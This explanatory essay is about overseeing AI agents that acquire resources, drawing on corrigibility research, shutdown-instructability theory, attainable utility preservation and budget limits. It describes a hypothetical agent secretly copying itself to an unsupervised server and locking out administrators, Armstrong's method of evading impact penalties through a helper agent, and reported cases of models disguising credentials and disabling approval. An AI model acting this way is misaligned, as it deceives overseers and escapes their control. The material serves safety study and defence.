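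The usual answer to Yudkowsky's argument is that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can confirm the solution in a minute, and software can verify a long mathematical proof line by line. This works when there is a definite standard of correctness and the checker can see everything relevant. A plan that acts on the world has effects that the written plan doesn't show, so the answer addresses only part of his argument. The argument applies little to a backup server, whose possible uses the engineer understands well. But the experiments suggest that companies will have trouble much sooner than he describes, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that they were competent to refuse.

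### Asking the agent, and asking other models

If an agent is honest, people could ask it what they have overlooked. Before approving a plan, an engineer could ask which of its effects they would object to if they understood them, or which questions they should have asked. A data agent that knew the company wanted to supervise its machines could answer that the new server would have no approval software. This is a good way to address overlooked effects, and it takes little effort to try.

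The reply depends on the agent being able to tell which effects matter. Every plan has thousands of effects, and the agent has to select a few to mention. Its selection will improve some of the engineer's beliefs and may make others less accurate, so no agent could follow a rule never to mislead anyone about anything. It can at most avoid misleading people about things they care about, which requires understanding their values. An agent can be honest without understanding them, and if training also rewarded it for approval, that could skew what it mentions in the same way as its plans. This is less of a problem in routine work, because a company can write down most of what it cares about.

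Other models can also help with checking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners already used another tool or agent to review an agent's work. A model doesn't get tired, as Anthropic's classifier showed, but it can be misled by what it reads or become too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that audited other models' work, half of it flawed. Without a record of how the audited model had reached its answer, the auditors missed 1.4% of the flawed work and raised false alarms on 39% of the sound work. With a detailed record, they missed none of the flawed work, but false alarms rose to 60%.

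Avoiding those few misses is worth the extra false alarms only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 1% of the work were flawed, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct even without the detailed record, and the engineer would again be clicking through warnings that are nearly always wrong. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it concerned reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* also suggests using one model to check the record and another to judge the result, so that the worker's account of its own reasoning does not influence both.

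A person who relies on a helper's summary also has to trust the helper. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own design, since a confident but wrong statement above the buttons could mislead reviewers more than a confusing log would. Their volunteers saw only correct statements. The researchers propose another experiment in which some statements are deliberately wrong or incomplete, to test whether reviewers would open the linked evidence and notice.

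## Agents that volunteer their plans and ask before gaining resources

So far, the engineer overseeing the agent has had to think of the right question, check the answer and still be paying attention at the fiftieth prompt. The experiments suggest that few people manage this. Researchers who study corrigibility would give part of this work to the agent. A corrigible agent would want the engineer to be able to correct it, so it might mention, before anyone asked, that the new server has no approval software.

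### From not deceiving people to keeping them informed

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four minimum conditions for an AI system to count as corrigible. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair the measure or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

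Plan B violates several of these conditions, since the copy would run where the company cannot stop it and the agent would have to pass it off as a backup. But if the rented server in plan A comes without approval software, the agent could satisfy all four conditions, read literally, without telling the engineer, even though this is the most important fact about the server. No safety measure has broken, because the server never had one, and the agent has not deceived anyone by leaving the fact out of its request.

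Researchers disagree about whether corrigibility should include volunteering such facts. A later list on Arbital adds that the agent should not obscure its thinking. But the list leaves active help out of the basic definition, because designers might prefer an agent that stays passive while they shut it down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers passivity a dead end. He regards an agent's willingness to volunteer its thoughts and plans as one of the clearest signs of corrigibility.

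Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word even more broadly. He wants AI systems to help him find and correct mistakes in them, stay informed about what they do and avoid unpleasant surprises. He also wants them to help him acquire resources "and remain in effective control of them". On this view, an agent may be right to gather resources, depending on who controls them.

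Suppose the data agent sells the company's spare computing time and earns $10,000. If the money goes to an account that the finance department manages, the company gains it. If the money goes to an account that only the agent can open, the agent gains it, even if the account is in the company's name and the agent means to spend every dollar on the company's work. For the server, the engineer can similarly ask who will hold the login details, who can switch the machine off, and whether the company could do either without the agent's help. The engineer can check much of this from facts about the arrangement, without knowing the agent's intent.

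The principal needs a say in whether to acquire a resource at all, as well as control over it afterwards. Harms warns against building an agent that simply tries to give its principal as much power as possible. Such an agent might first seize enormous power for the principal, whether or not the principal wanted it, and only then let the principal switch it off.

### Cora's plan to make Prince rich

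Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would treat itself as a tool that may have flaws and try to keep its principal able to find and fix them. He expects other good habits to follow from this. The agent would obey orders because they are a way of correcting it, and it would keep people informed because they cannot correct what they do not know about.

A reader of the proposal suggested treating corrigibility as a limit on some other goal instead, so that an agent might make paperclips, for example, but always shut down on request. Harms replied that the two aims would always conflict, because the agent could spend any spare time or money either on making more paperclips or on looking for its own flaws. The reader thought an agent could be corrigible without looking for its own flaws. The disagreement matters to the engineer because an agent bound only to shut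 down on request would stop when told to, but would have no particular reason to mention the server beforehand.

Harms wrote short stories about Cora, a corrigible AI, and Prince, her principal, to illustrate the behaviour he wants. He does not claim that they show how to build such an AI. In one story, Cora notices that the needs of poor people around the world distract Prince. A large amount of money would help meet those needs, leaving him more attention for correcting her. She considers selling services to the public, trading stocks and stealing, but rejects each because it could have consequences she cannot foresee. Instead, she spends her free time on research, designs and writing that Prince could use to become rich, and tells him at the next natural opportunity. He then tells her that without his explicit permission, she may do only theoretical research on certain subjects, such as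 medicine and entertainment, and may share it only with him.

Cora's intent was good. She wanted the money only as a means, Prince would have controlled it, and she had already rejected the riskier ways of getting it. Prince restricted her anyway. The story does not give his reasons, but he may have thought that research on certain subjects could be dangerous even if it was never published, or he may not have wanted to be rich. An overseer who asked only whether Cora meant well would have approved the whole project and lost the chance to limit it.

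Cora also told Prince about her work only after she had started. This did little harm because she had produced only drafts, which he could ignore or destroy. If she had begun by trading stocks, he might not have heard about it until she had lost his savings. The story therefore suggests that an agent may start before telling anyone only if the principal could still undo everything it has done. Under that rule, the data agent could compare server prices but not copy customer records to a server. A weakness of the rule is that it relies on the agent to judge what can be undone, which Cora did well because Harms wrote her that way.

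In another story, Prince asks Cora to do the laundry. She realizes she could hire a cheap laundry service, use the time she saved to earn money, and get more washing done for less. Prince isn't available to discuss it, so she does the laundry in the usual way and can raise the idea later. Similarly, an agent working overnight, when nobody can answer, could carry on with methods the company already knows and save its request for a server until morning.

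This caution can make an agent fail its task. Harms also imagines a test in which Cora has to break into a target machine that turns out not to respond. She could reach it by breaking into the system that launches it, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that Prince intended this as a creative solution. Unable to ask him, she reports the problem and fails the test. OpenAI's long-running model, by contrast, disguised a credential to get past a scanner. A company that scored its agents only on completed tasks would rate Cora below that model.

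### The cost of telling people too much

An agent that reported everything would bring back approval fatigue, because its voluntary notices would take up the same attention as approval prompts. Harms addresses this in several stories. In one, Cora decides not to share her thoughts about a bird outside the window, because distracting Prince would make him less able to correct her.

Sometimes Cora gets it wrong, and Prince complains that she bothers him with trivial matters, such as having blown out a candle. She worries that if she went quiet, he might miss something important, so she asks for a few minutes to find out what he wants. He is busy, so she waits half an hour. They agree which things she should tell him at once, which can wait for a natural opportunity, and which she should only write in her journal. They also set a date to check whether she has become too quiet.

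The choice each time is a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the chance that the principal would object to something, *h* the harm if the principal doesn't hear of it, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Telling is worthwhile if

$$q \times h > c$$

If a notice takes the engineer two minutes to read, and cleaning up after an unwanted server takes five hours (300 minutes), the agent should mention the server whenever the chance of an objection is above 2/300, or about 0.7%. For most requests for money, machines or access, the chance would be higher than that.

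The problem is that the agent estimates *q* and *h* itself. Cora discovers that rice flour is a cheap and effective treatment for stomach ulcers. She is looking for ways to make money and sees none in this, so she leaves it in her journal. When Prince finds it and asks why she never mentioned its value to sick people, she says she doesn't care about that. He tells her to bring up anything of great humanitarian interest in future. She hasn't hidden the discovery, but she and Prince have different ideas of what is worth his attention, so he learns of it only by reading her journal.

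A company can reduce this problem by deciding some cases in advance. It could require the data agent to report every new machine, payment and access key immediately, and leave only routine matters to the agent's judgement. The journal is still a useful check on that judgement. Harms has Cora write the main entries in whatever way comes easily and put explanations for Prince in a separate part, because forcing her thoughts into a more readable form might conceal a flaw. OpenAI avoids scoring a model's chain of thought for a similar reason.

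### What informed control requires of the agent

Stories do not specify how much the agent has to tell. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives definitions precise enough to address this question in the simplified case of a single decision to shut the agent down. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to stop, or open a new window when asked to stop.

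They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. The first is *obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the human asks. The second is that the agent ensures the human's *vigilance*, which means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would have the worse expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what the human knows}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid \text{what the human knows}] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the human asks for shutdown}$$

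Here *U* is the value of the outcome to the human, and *U* with the subscript "off" is that value if the agent shuts down. The third condition, *caution*, requires that shutting the agent down not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. If the company's only backups were on the agent's server, the engineer might be right to leave even a misbehaving agent running.

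Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the human an expected value of at least zero. The second condition matters most for disclosure because it makes the human's vigilance partly the agent's responsibility. If the engineer is too tired to follow an explanation, a shutdown instructable agent cannot take advantage of careless approval. It has to explain better, wait, or give up the request.

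Vigilance in this sense is very demanding because the expected value depends on what the agent will actually do later, not on what the engineer believes it will do. An engineer who approves a server for plan B because the request looks ordinary has not been vigilant, however carefully they read it. Without information about later steps, the engineer could be sure of being vigilant only by refusing every such request. If one request in 100 served plan B, 99 of those refusals would be needless, and the engineer could avoid them if every agent truthfully described its plan. Carey and Everitt make the general point that people who know more about an agent's future behaviour can stay vigilant with fewer requests for shutdown.

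They also use these definitions to examine earlier designs. In *utility indifference*, designers give the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, set so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. A later version, *causal indifference*, also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and not to create helpers that would resist it. But this version still gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly. An indifferent data agent would gain nothing by hiding the truth about the server to avoid shutdown or by volunteering it.

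Shutdown instructability permits an agent to gain resources by deceit if the agent is useful enough. The definition forbids manipulating the human about shutdown, but allows manipulation about other things if the overall result is still good for the human. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not shut it down, because they are better off with it running.

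Training an agent to ensure vigilance is also difficult in practice, because developers need to know when the human should have refused, and that depends on what the human values. If developers could write those values down exactly, they could build them into the agent and would have much less need for its requests. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the human.

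### Ranking honesty above the task

An agent that cares about both honesty and its task may lie when the task is important enough. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by scoring the agent on five separate objectives, with weights that keep the lower ones from outweighing the higher ones. In the basic model, the agent has an action in mind and can wait for the human's answer, act at once after disabling its off switch, or switch itself off. The human and the agent may know different things about the situation. The agent's total score is

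$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

where the *U*s are its scores on the five objectives and the αs are their weights. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest possible penalty for a lack of caution is 0.5.

| Objective | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait for the human's answer | −1 to 1 | 100 |
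| 2. Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 70 |
| 3. Say only true things | −1 or 1 | 60 |
| 4. Avoid side effects that close off later options | −1 to 0 | 50 |
| 5. Do the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

A single lie moves the third score from 1 to −1, which costs 2 × 60 = 120 points. At the very most, the lie could improve the caution score from −1 to 0, worth 50 points, and the task score from −10 to 10, worth 20. The agent would lose at least 50 points overall, so no server could be useful enough to lie for. If *B* is the highest possible task score, the general condition is

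$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Nayebi proves that, under similar conditions on the other weights, the best policy in a single round is to wait for the human, leave the off switch alone and send only true messages. The agent does its task as well as it can within those limits.

Truthfulness here covers only the messages that the agent sends. It scores 1 if every sentence is true, so an agent that says nothing scores as well as one that gives a full account. An agent that says the server will run a nightly backup, but doesn't mention the copy of itself, also scores 1. Nayebi relies on the fourth objective to block true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. This helps if the caution score reflects the danger, but then the engineer's protection comes from that score, because the honesty rule doesn't penalize omissions.

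The proof that the human benefits also assumes vigilance, as Carey and Everitt define it, and caution. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone does not guarantee a benefit, because a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. It might wait, tell the truth and then carry out a harmful action that the human has approved. In the experiments on approval prompts, people approved many harmful requests even with a ledger in front of them, so vigilance would probably be the harder assumption for a company to meet.

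For tasks with many rounds, Nayebi proves a limit on how often the agent will break the rules if its scores and planning are slightly inaccurate. New agents that it creates must inherit the five objectives, which would rule out a copy that resists correction. However, the theorem requires each objective to have a safety margin larger than

$$\frac{2 B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where *B*ₘₐₓ is the sum of the first four weights plus the greatest possible contribution from the task, and γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now. The margin for caution is always less than α₄. As the smallest of the first four weights, α₄ is less than a quarter of *B*ₘₐₓ. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that counts tomorrow's reward at less than a ninth of today's has little reason to collect resources for later in the first place. For agents that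 plan ahead, which are the ones that would want a server, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Nayebi does not present the design as ready for current language models, and developers would still have to find a way to measure each objective. The ranking is useful even without the theorems. In ordinary training on approval, an agent can make up for a misleading statement by doing the task well, and a large enough gap between the weights prevents this.

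### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have turned parts of these ideas into written rules for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to be open with their principals about their motives and reasoning without being asked. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on agreement beforehand. Before a model works independently for a long time, it and the user should agree on which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects (such as spending) are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI also tells its models not to make accumulating computing power, login details or other resources a goal of their own.

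Under OpenAI's rule, Cora would have needed Prince's agreement before starting her research, and he could have set the limits first. The rule against collecting resources for their own sake helps the engineer less, because both plan A and plan B use the server as a means to something else. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. When Astra set up an hourly helper in OpenAI's simulated test, it switched off per-action approval without asking, which is hard to reconcile with staying inside an agreed scope.

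Neither company wants the complete obedience that Harms describes. In one story, Prince orders Cora to kill a burglar. She warns him that killing is irreversible and suggests disabling the man instead, but when Prince insists, she obeys. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but forbids it to resist correction through lies or sabotage. Harms accepts that misuse is probably the greatest flaw of his approach. He still prefers it because a model that also has its own values might decide that resisting shutdown is right. A purely corrigible agent gives its disclosures to its principal, so they protect nobody else. If the engineer were the one who wanted an unsupervised server, Cora would explain the risks and then help set it up.

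### Whether dangerous agents would disclose anything

An agent that reliably volunteers its plans already has much of what developers want from an aligned agent, so training may produce this openness mainly in agents that would have been safe anyway. If 1% of agents had a harmful plan and disclosure failed in 10% of agents regardless of their plans, only one agent in 1,000 would have a harmful plan and hide it. But whatever went wrong in training to give an agent a harmful plan may also have taught it to hide that plan. If every agent with a harmful plan hid it, the number would be one in 100, the same as with no disclosure at all.

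Christiano replies that an agent can be wrong about many things and still be open. An agent that misunderstands which data the company values may still know that the engineer doesn't want it to lie. He argues that judging whether an action would mislead someone is easier than devising a clever deception, so an agent capable of the deception should also be capable of the judgement. Even an agent with a rough idea of the engineer's preferences can tell that the engineer wants it to understand them better. It would therefore help the engineer correct it, and would build successors that are easier to correct. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam.

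This applies only to agents that act on what their overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to stay informed. Christiano accepts that an agent is much more fragile if it cooperates only because cooperation serves its long-term goals. If those goals differ slightly from the overseer's, the two become opponents, and the agent has a reason to hide the difference. Harms makes a similar point about partial success. A system that cares only about being easy to shut down might learn to imitate honesty while developers are training it, then stop once stopping was no longer risky.

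Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a system will stay corrigible as it becomes more capable. A principle that makes a weak system cooperative might lead to extreme behaviour when a far more intelligent system reconsiders it. He would therefore rely only on a principle simple enough for people to state formally and check. Paul Christiano answers that the system would not consult corrigibility as a principle it could reinterpret, because training would have shaped how it reasons. He gives about even odds that researchers will find a clean concept of corrigibility that they can state in advance and that proves important for analysing AI systems. He concedes that corrigibility learned in training can fail in unfamiliar situations and does not adequately protect against its own failure.

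The argument also depends on the agent reporting the flaws that need correcting. Suppose it has 100 flaws, and in each round it reports 70% of those that remain and the developers fix them. After four rounds, fewer than one is left on average. Now suppose ten of the 100 affect what the agent considers worth reporting, as with Cora and the rice flour, and the agent never reports them. After four rounds the reports have nearly stopped, and the developers may conclude that the agent is sound when it still has all ten flaws. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at Harms's institute, agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers can reach it by finding failures and patching them. He thinks they would need a much deeper understanding of how AI systems work.

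Nobody has tested these arguments on systems as capable as those Yudkowsky and Christiano have in mind. For present agents, the objection is only partly right, because many of the cases a company worries about involve no concealment. Cora had nothing to hide, and the agent that forgets to mention the missing approval software may have nothing to hide either. Openness in such agents also makes plan B harder to carry out. If agents with harmless plans routinely say what a server will run, who can log in and when it will shut down, an agent following plan B would stand out if it stayed silent. To avoid that, it would have to make specific false statements, which the engineer can check.

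## Limits on resources that do not depend on reading intent

Some of an agent's false statements will pass every check, so a company also needs to limit what the agent can do after an engineer believes one. A limit on money, machines or access works the same way whether the agent is following plan A or plan B, so nobody has to find out which.

### Budgets and running totals

Suppose a company sends every purchase above $500 to an engineer and lets smaller ones through. An agent that makes twelve purchases of $450 spends $5,400, and the engineer sees none of the requests. The agent may not be trying to avoid the rule, since many ordinary things cost $450. If the software instead keeps a running total with a limit of $2,000, it stops the fifth purchase, which would bring the total to $2,250.

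The budget should belong to the project and count everything its agents spend across all sessions, including future payments. If the count restarts with each session, an agent that works in twelve sessions can again spend $5,400. The same problem arises if every agent has its own budget and one agent can start others. Future payments count because a server at $150 a month costs $1,800 over a year. If the software counted only the first month, a $2,000 budget would allow thirteen servers, which would cost $23,400 a year.

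Access rights are harder to add up because the danger depends on how they combine. An agent that can read customer records can leak them only if it can also send data out of the company. Twenty rights make 190 pairs, too many to review, but a company can list the few combinations it considers most dangerous and require approval before granting an agent any right that would complete one.

It can also make rights expire. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it recommends limiting an agent's access to what each task needs and using temporary credentials for sensitive actions. In the earlier example of 100 access keys, the chance of at least one leak within a year was 39%. If each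 key worked for only a week, and the risk of a leak were proportional to that time, the chance would fall to about 1%. Expiry also helps when an agent's purpose changes, because an old key, such as one to a forgotten backup server, would stop working.

Computing power, at least, can be measured in server-hours. If the nightly backup takes an hour, plan A needs about 30 server-hours a month, while a copy of the agent running around the clock needs about 720. A monthly limit of 40 would allow plan A and stop plan B's copy on its second day. The cloud provider would have to enforce the limit through an account that the agent cannot change, since plan B begins by locking out the administrators. Even then, 40 hours might be long enough for the copy to move to somebody else's machine. A running total of purchases would also not include computing power that an agent takes without buying, as in the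 mining incident at Alibaba.

### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

A company cannot write a separate budget for every kind of power an agent might gain. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Since resources help with almost any goal, even randomly chosen goals can reveal a gain in power. The agent maximises

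$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

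Suppose the data agent can either back up its files to a slow company machine or rent a server, and the server offer expires tonight. The figures are invented, and λ is 1.

| | Do nothing | Use the company machine | Rent the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to store data | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Ability to run calculations | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Ability to stay switched on | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Total change | 0 | 2 | 12 |
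| Penalty (change divided by 30) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Reward for the backup | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The agent uses the company machine. It would rent the server if λ were below 0.6 and do nothing if λ were above 12. The penalty for the server is 0.40 whether the agent would use it for a backup or for a copy of itself.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid games, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. However, the version that learned by trial and error failed the game most relevant to oversight by disabling an off switch that would otherwise have ended the game within two steps. The agent could still have disabled the switch after waiting one step, so disabling it at once barely changed what the agent could achieve.

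The server example has the same flaw if the offer doesn't expire. An agent that can rent the server a minute later has almost the same abilities whether it rents now or waits, so the penalty for renting now nearly disappears. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the two choices after several further steps of inaction. This works for the off switch, because by then the waiting agent is off, but not for a server that the agent can still rent next week.

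The method seems to work in large environments too. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single random goal was enough for agents to finish their tasks and avoid many side effects. Nayebi's caution objective has a similar aim.

### The baseline and many small gains

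Whether AUP catches a series of small gains depends on its *baseline*, the situation it compares the agent's action to. The formula above uses *stepwise inaction*, where the agent does nothing at this step. Another choice is the *inaction* baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted.

Suppose an agent can rent one small server at each of twelve steps. Each server earns it 3 points and adds 1 point of ability. With stepwise inaction, the agent loses 1 point when it rents each server. Every server brings a net gain of 2 points, so the agent rents all twelve. With the inaction baseline, it loses 1 point at every step for each point of ability it has gained so far. The first server then brings a total penalty of 12 points, the second 11, and so on. Renting all twelve would earn 36 points and bring a penalty of 78, and the agent does best to rent none until the last few steps.

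Stepwise inaction therefore has the same flaw as the $500 rule, while the inaction baseline works more like a running total. Turner and colleagues still preferred stepwise inaction, because the inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal and then throws it away, since the vase would have been lost without the robot. A data agent might similarly save some files from deletion, collect its reward and then delete them.

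A third option is to compare everything with the starting state, but this penalises changes that the agent did not cause, such as the normal growth of the company's data. A budget mostly avoids these problems by counting only what the agents acquire. However, it limits only the resources that someone thought to include.

### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that AUP measures only what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent can escape the penalty by giving power to another agent. In his example, a robot wants to press a button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would let it teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty works at first, and the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it never gets closer to an alcove or further from one. But if it can build a second robot from nearby materials, it can do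 so without changing its own distance from the alcoves. The second robot then goes straight to an alcove and teleports to the button, while the first does nothing and incurs no penalty.

Plan B has much the same structure. AUP would normally penalise the agent for putting a copy on the server, because being able to use the copy would add to the original's abilities. But the agent could program the copy to delete itself if the original ever started pursuing one of the goals in the formula. The original's measured abilities would then be the same as if the copy did not exist. Armstrong thought the construction process was the most debatable part of his argument, because an agent might not be able to build such a helper without incurring a penalty along the way.

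Alex Turner replied on his website, TurnTrout, that the formula should measure the agent's ability to achieve its *own* goal, since agents seek power mainly for that purpose. A copy that helped the agent reach its goal would then count as a gain, and the agent could no longer hide the copy by keeping its other abilities constant.

Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent could program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper was finished on schedule, but not if it was finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn would then lead to equally good results, so no step of the construction would look like a gain over doing nothing. Armstrong thinks the underlying problem is that an agent can restrict its own future actions, which lowers its measured power while something else acts for it. Turner largely agreed but did not think this doomed the approach.

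Turner now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as a trained agent's goal, because rewards shape what the agent learns but do not necessarily become the goal it pursues. If he is right, even a perfect penalty in the reward would not guarantee that the trained agent avoids gaining power.

Armstrong's objection is weaker against an ordinary budget. If the company pays for every server, its bill includes them all, whichever agent uses them. The bill would not include anything the copy earns or takes elsewhere, so the company also needs to control whether its agents can start other agents outside its systems.

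### A penalty for language-model agents

AUP requires estimates of how well an agent could achieve each goal, which are hard to obtain for a language model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces these estimates with scores from other models, which act as overseers. The penalty is the total difference between the scores the overseers give an action and the scores they give a cautious alternative.

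They also adjust the strength of the penalty, λ, as results come in:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the last action turned out to be harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the safe alternative, the long-run rate of harm cannot stay above 5%.

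In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made three attempts at each of 300 programming tasks, with different limits on how long it could work. The shortest attempt was always the cautious alternative. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to plant a security flaw in its longest attempt. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each attempt after seeing it with four random files from the project.

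| Which attempt the system used | Attempts with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Chosen with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Chosen with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but solved far fewer tasks as a result. The overseers' judgement added little. A company that ignored the overseers and used the longest attempt on a random 9% of tasks would expect the same 5% of planted flaws and would solve about 13.5% of the tasks, compared with 14.3% for the system.

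The method learns which actions were harmful only after they are taken, so it has to let some harmful ones through. This may be acceptable for small errors that somebody soon finds, but not for a lockout like plan B's. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### Approval for actions that are hard to undo

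A company can reserve human approval for the actions that matter most instead of limiting amounts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes human oversight among its principles for managing agents. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, it recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The company can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

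Government guidance published in 2026, before the Consensus, contains much the same rule. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Singapore's digital ministry said in a written answer to parliament that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but the question it was answering described the framework as a voluntary code (MDDI, 2026). The joint guidance from the six agencies recommends human review or approval for high-impact actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, according to Mayer Brown. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) goes further and advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

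A request for a server could easily pass these tests. Renting the server is reversible, but what the agent can do with it may not be. Designers would therefore do better to classify a request by the worst use the agent could make of the resource.

They could also require approval whenever an action shifts control away from the company. This would cover a machine without approval software, an account that only the agent can open, and any change to the agent's own permissions. The engineer would not need to guess the agent's purpose, because requiring the approval software on the server would stop plan B without affecting the backup.

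Relaxing the rules for agents with good records is riskier here. An agent following plan B could run flawless backups for months, so its record would be no evidence that it wasn't following the plan. A company might let a reliable agent spend more without asking but still require approval for every shift of control. The Consensus's guidance on agents states a related gap in its coverage: it addresses agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as designed while effectively pursuing the wrong goals.

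### What limits cost and what they miss

Limits on resources can also block legitimate work. If the company's data grew until each backup took two hours, a limit of 40 server-hours would be used up after 20 nights, leaving about ten nights without a backup. To prevent this, somebody has to foresee the need or be available to raise the limit. If the limit is so tight that agents reach it every day, engineers will soon approve increases as automatically as they approve commands.

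Turner suggests starting AUP with a very strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. On TurnTrout, he argues that this would avoid catastrophe if the formula penalised catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan. A company could similarly start with a limit of ten server-hours and raise it until the backups finish. Plan B's copy needs 24 times as many server-hours as the backup, so a limit that allows the backup can stay well below what the copy needs. A storage limit may not be able to allow the backup and still block the copy, because the files needed to restart the agent could take up less space than the company's data.

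A limit also does not change an agent's goals. A drawing on the TurnTrout blog shows earlier attempts to limit an AI's impact as tripwires around a robot that is still trying to get past them. OpenAI's long-running model similarly tried to get past its scanner.

No resource budget can prevent harm that requires few resources. Leaking the raw invoice rows takes one email, and wiping the customer database takes one command. Requiring approval for irreversible actions could cover both, but the engineer would still have to recognise what was in the email's attachment.

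### Thresholds that require an explanation

A company can use a limit to decide when an agent has to explain itself. Suppose its agents make 200 small purchases a month, averaging $20 each, for a total of $4,000. An engineer who had to approve each one would get 200 prompts. Instead, the software could let purchases through until they reached $1,000, then block any more until the agent had stated what it held, what each item was for, who controlled it and when it would give it up. With a new statement due at every further $1,000, the engineer would read four a month and could spend some time on each. Because the software would apply the rule, the timing of these statements wouldn't depend on the agent's judgment of what was worth mentioning, which failed Cora with the rice flour.

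An agent could stay just below the threshold and never explain anything, but it would then hold less than $1,000 worth of purchases, a risk the company had already decided to accept. The threshold should therefore be an amount the company could afford to see misused. For shifts of control, it should be zero, so that the agent has to explain every one.

The company can then base the next limit on the agent's explanation. If the agent says that the backup takes an hour a night, the company can allow it 35 server-hours a month. An agent following plan B would have to either accept that limit, which its copy would use up in a day and a half, or ask for 720 hours and explain why a backup needs them.
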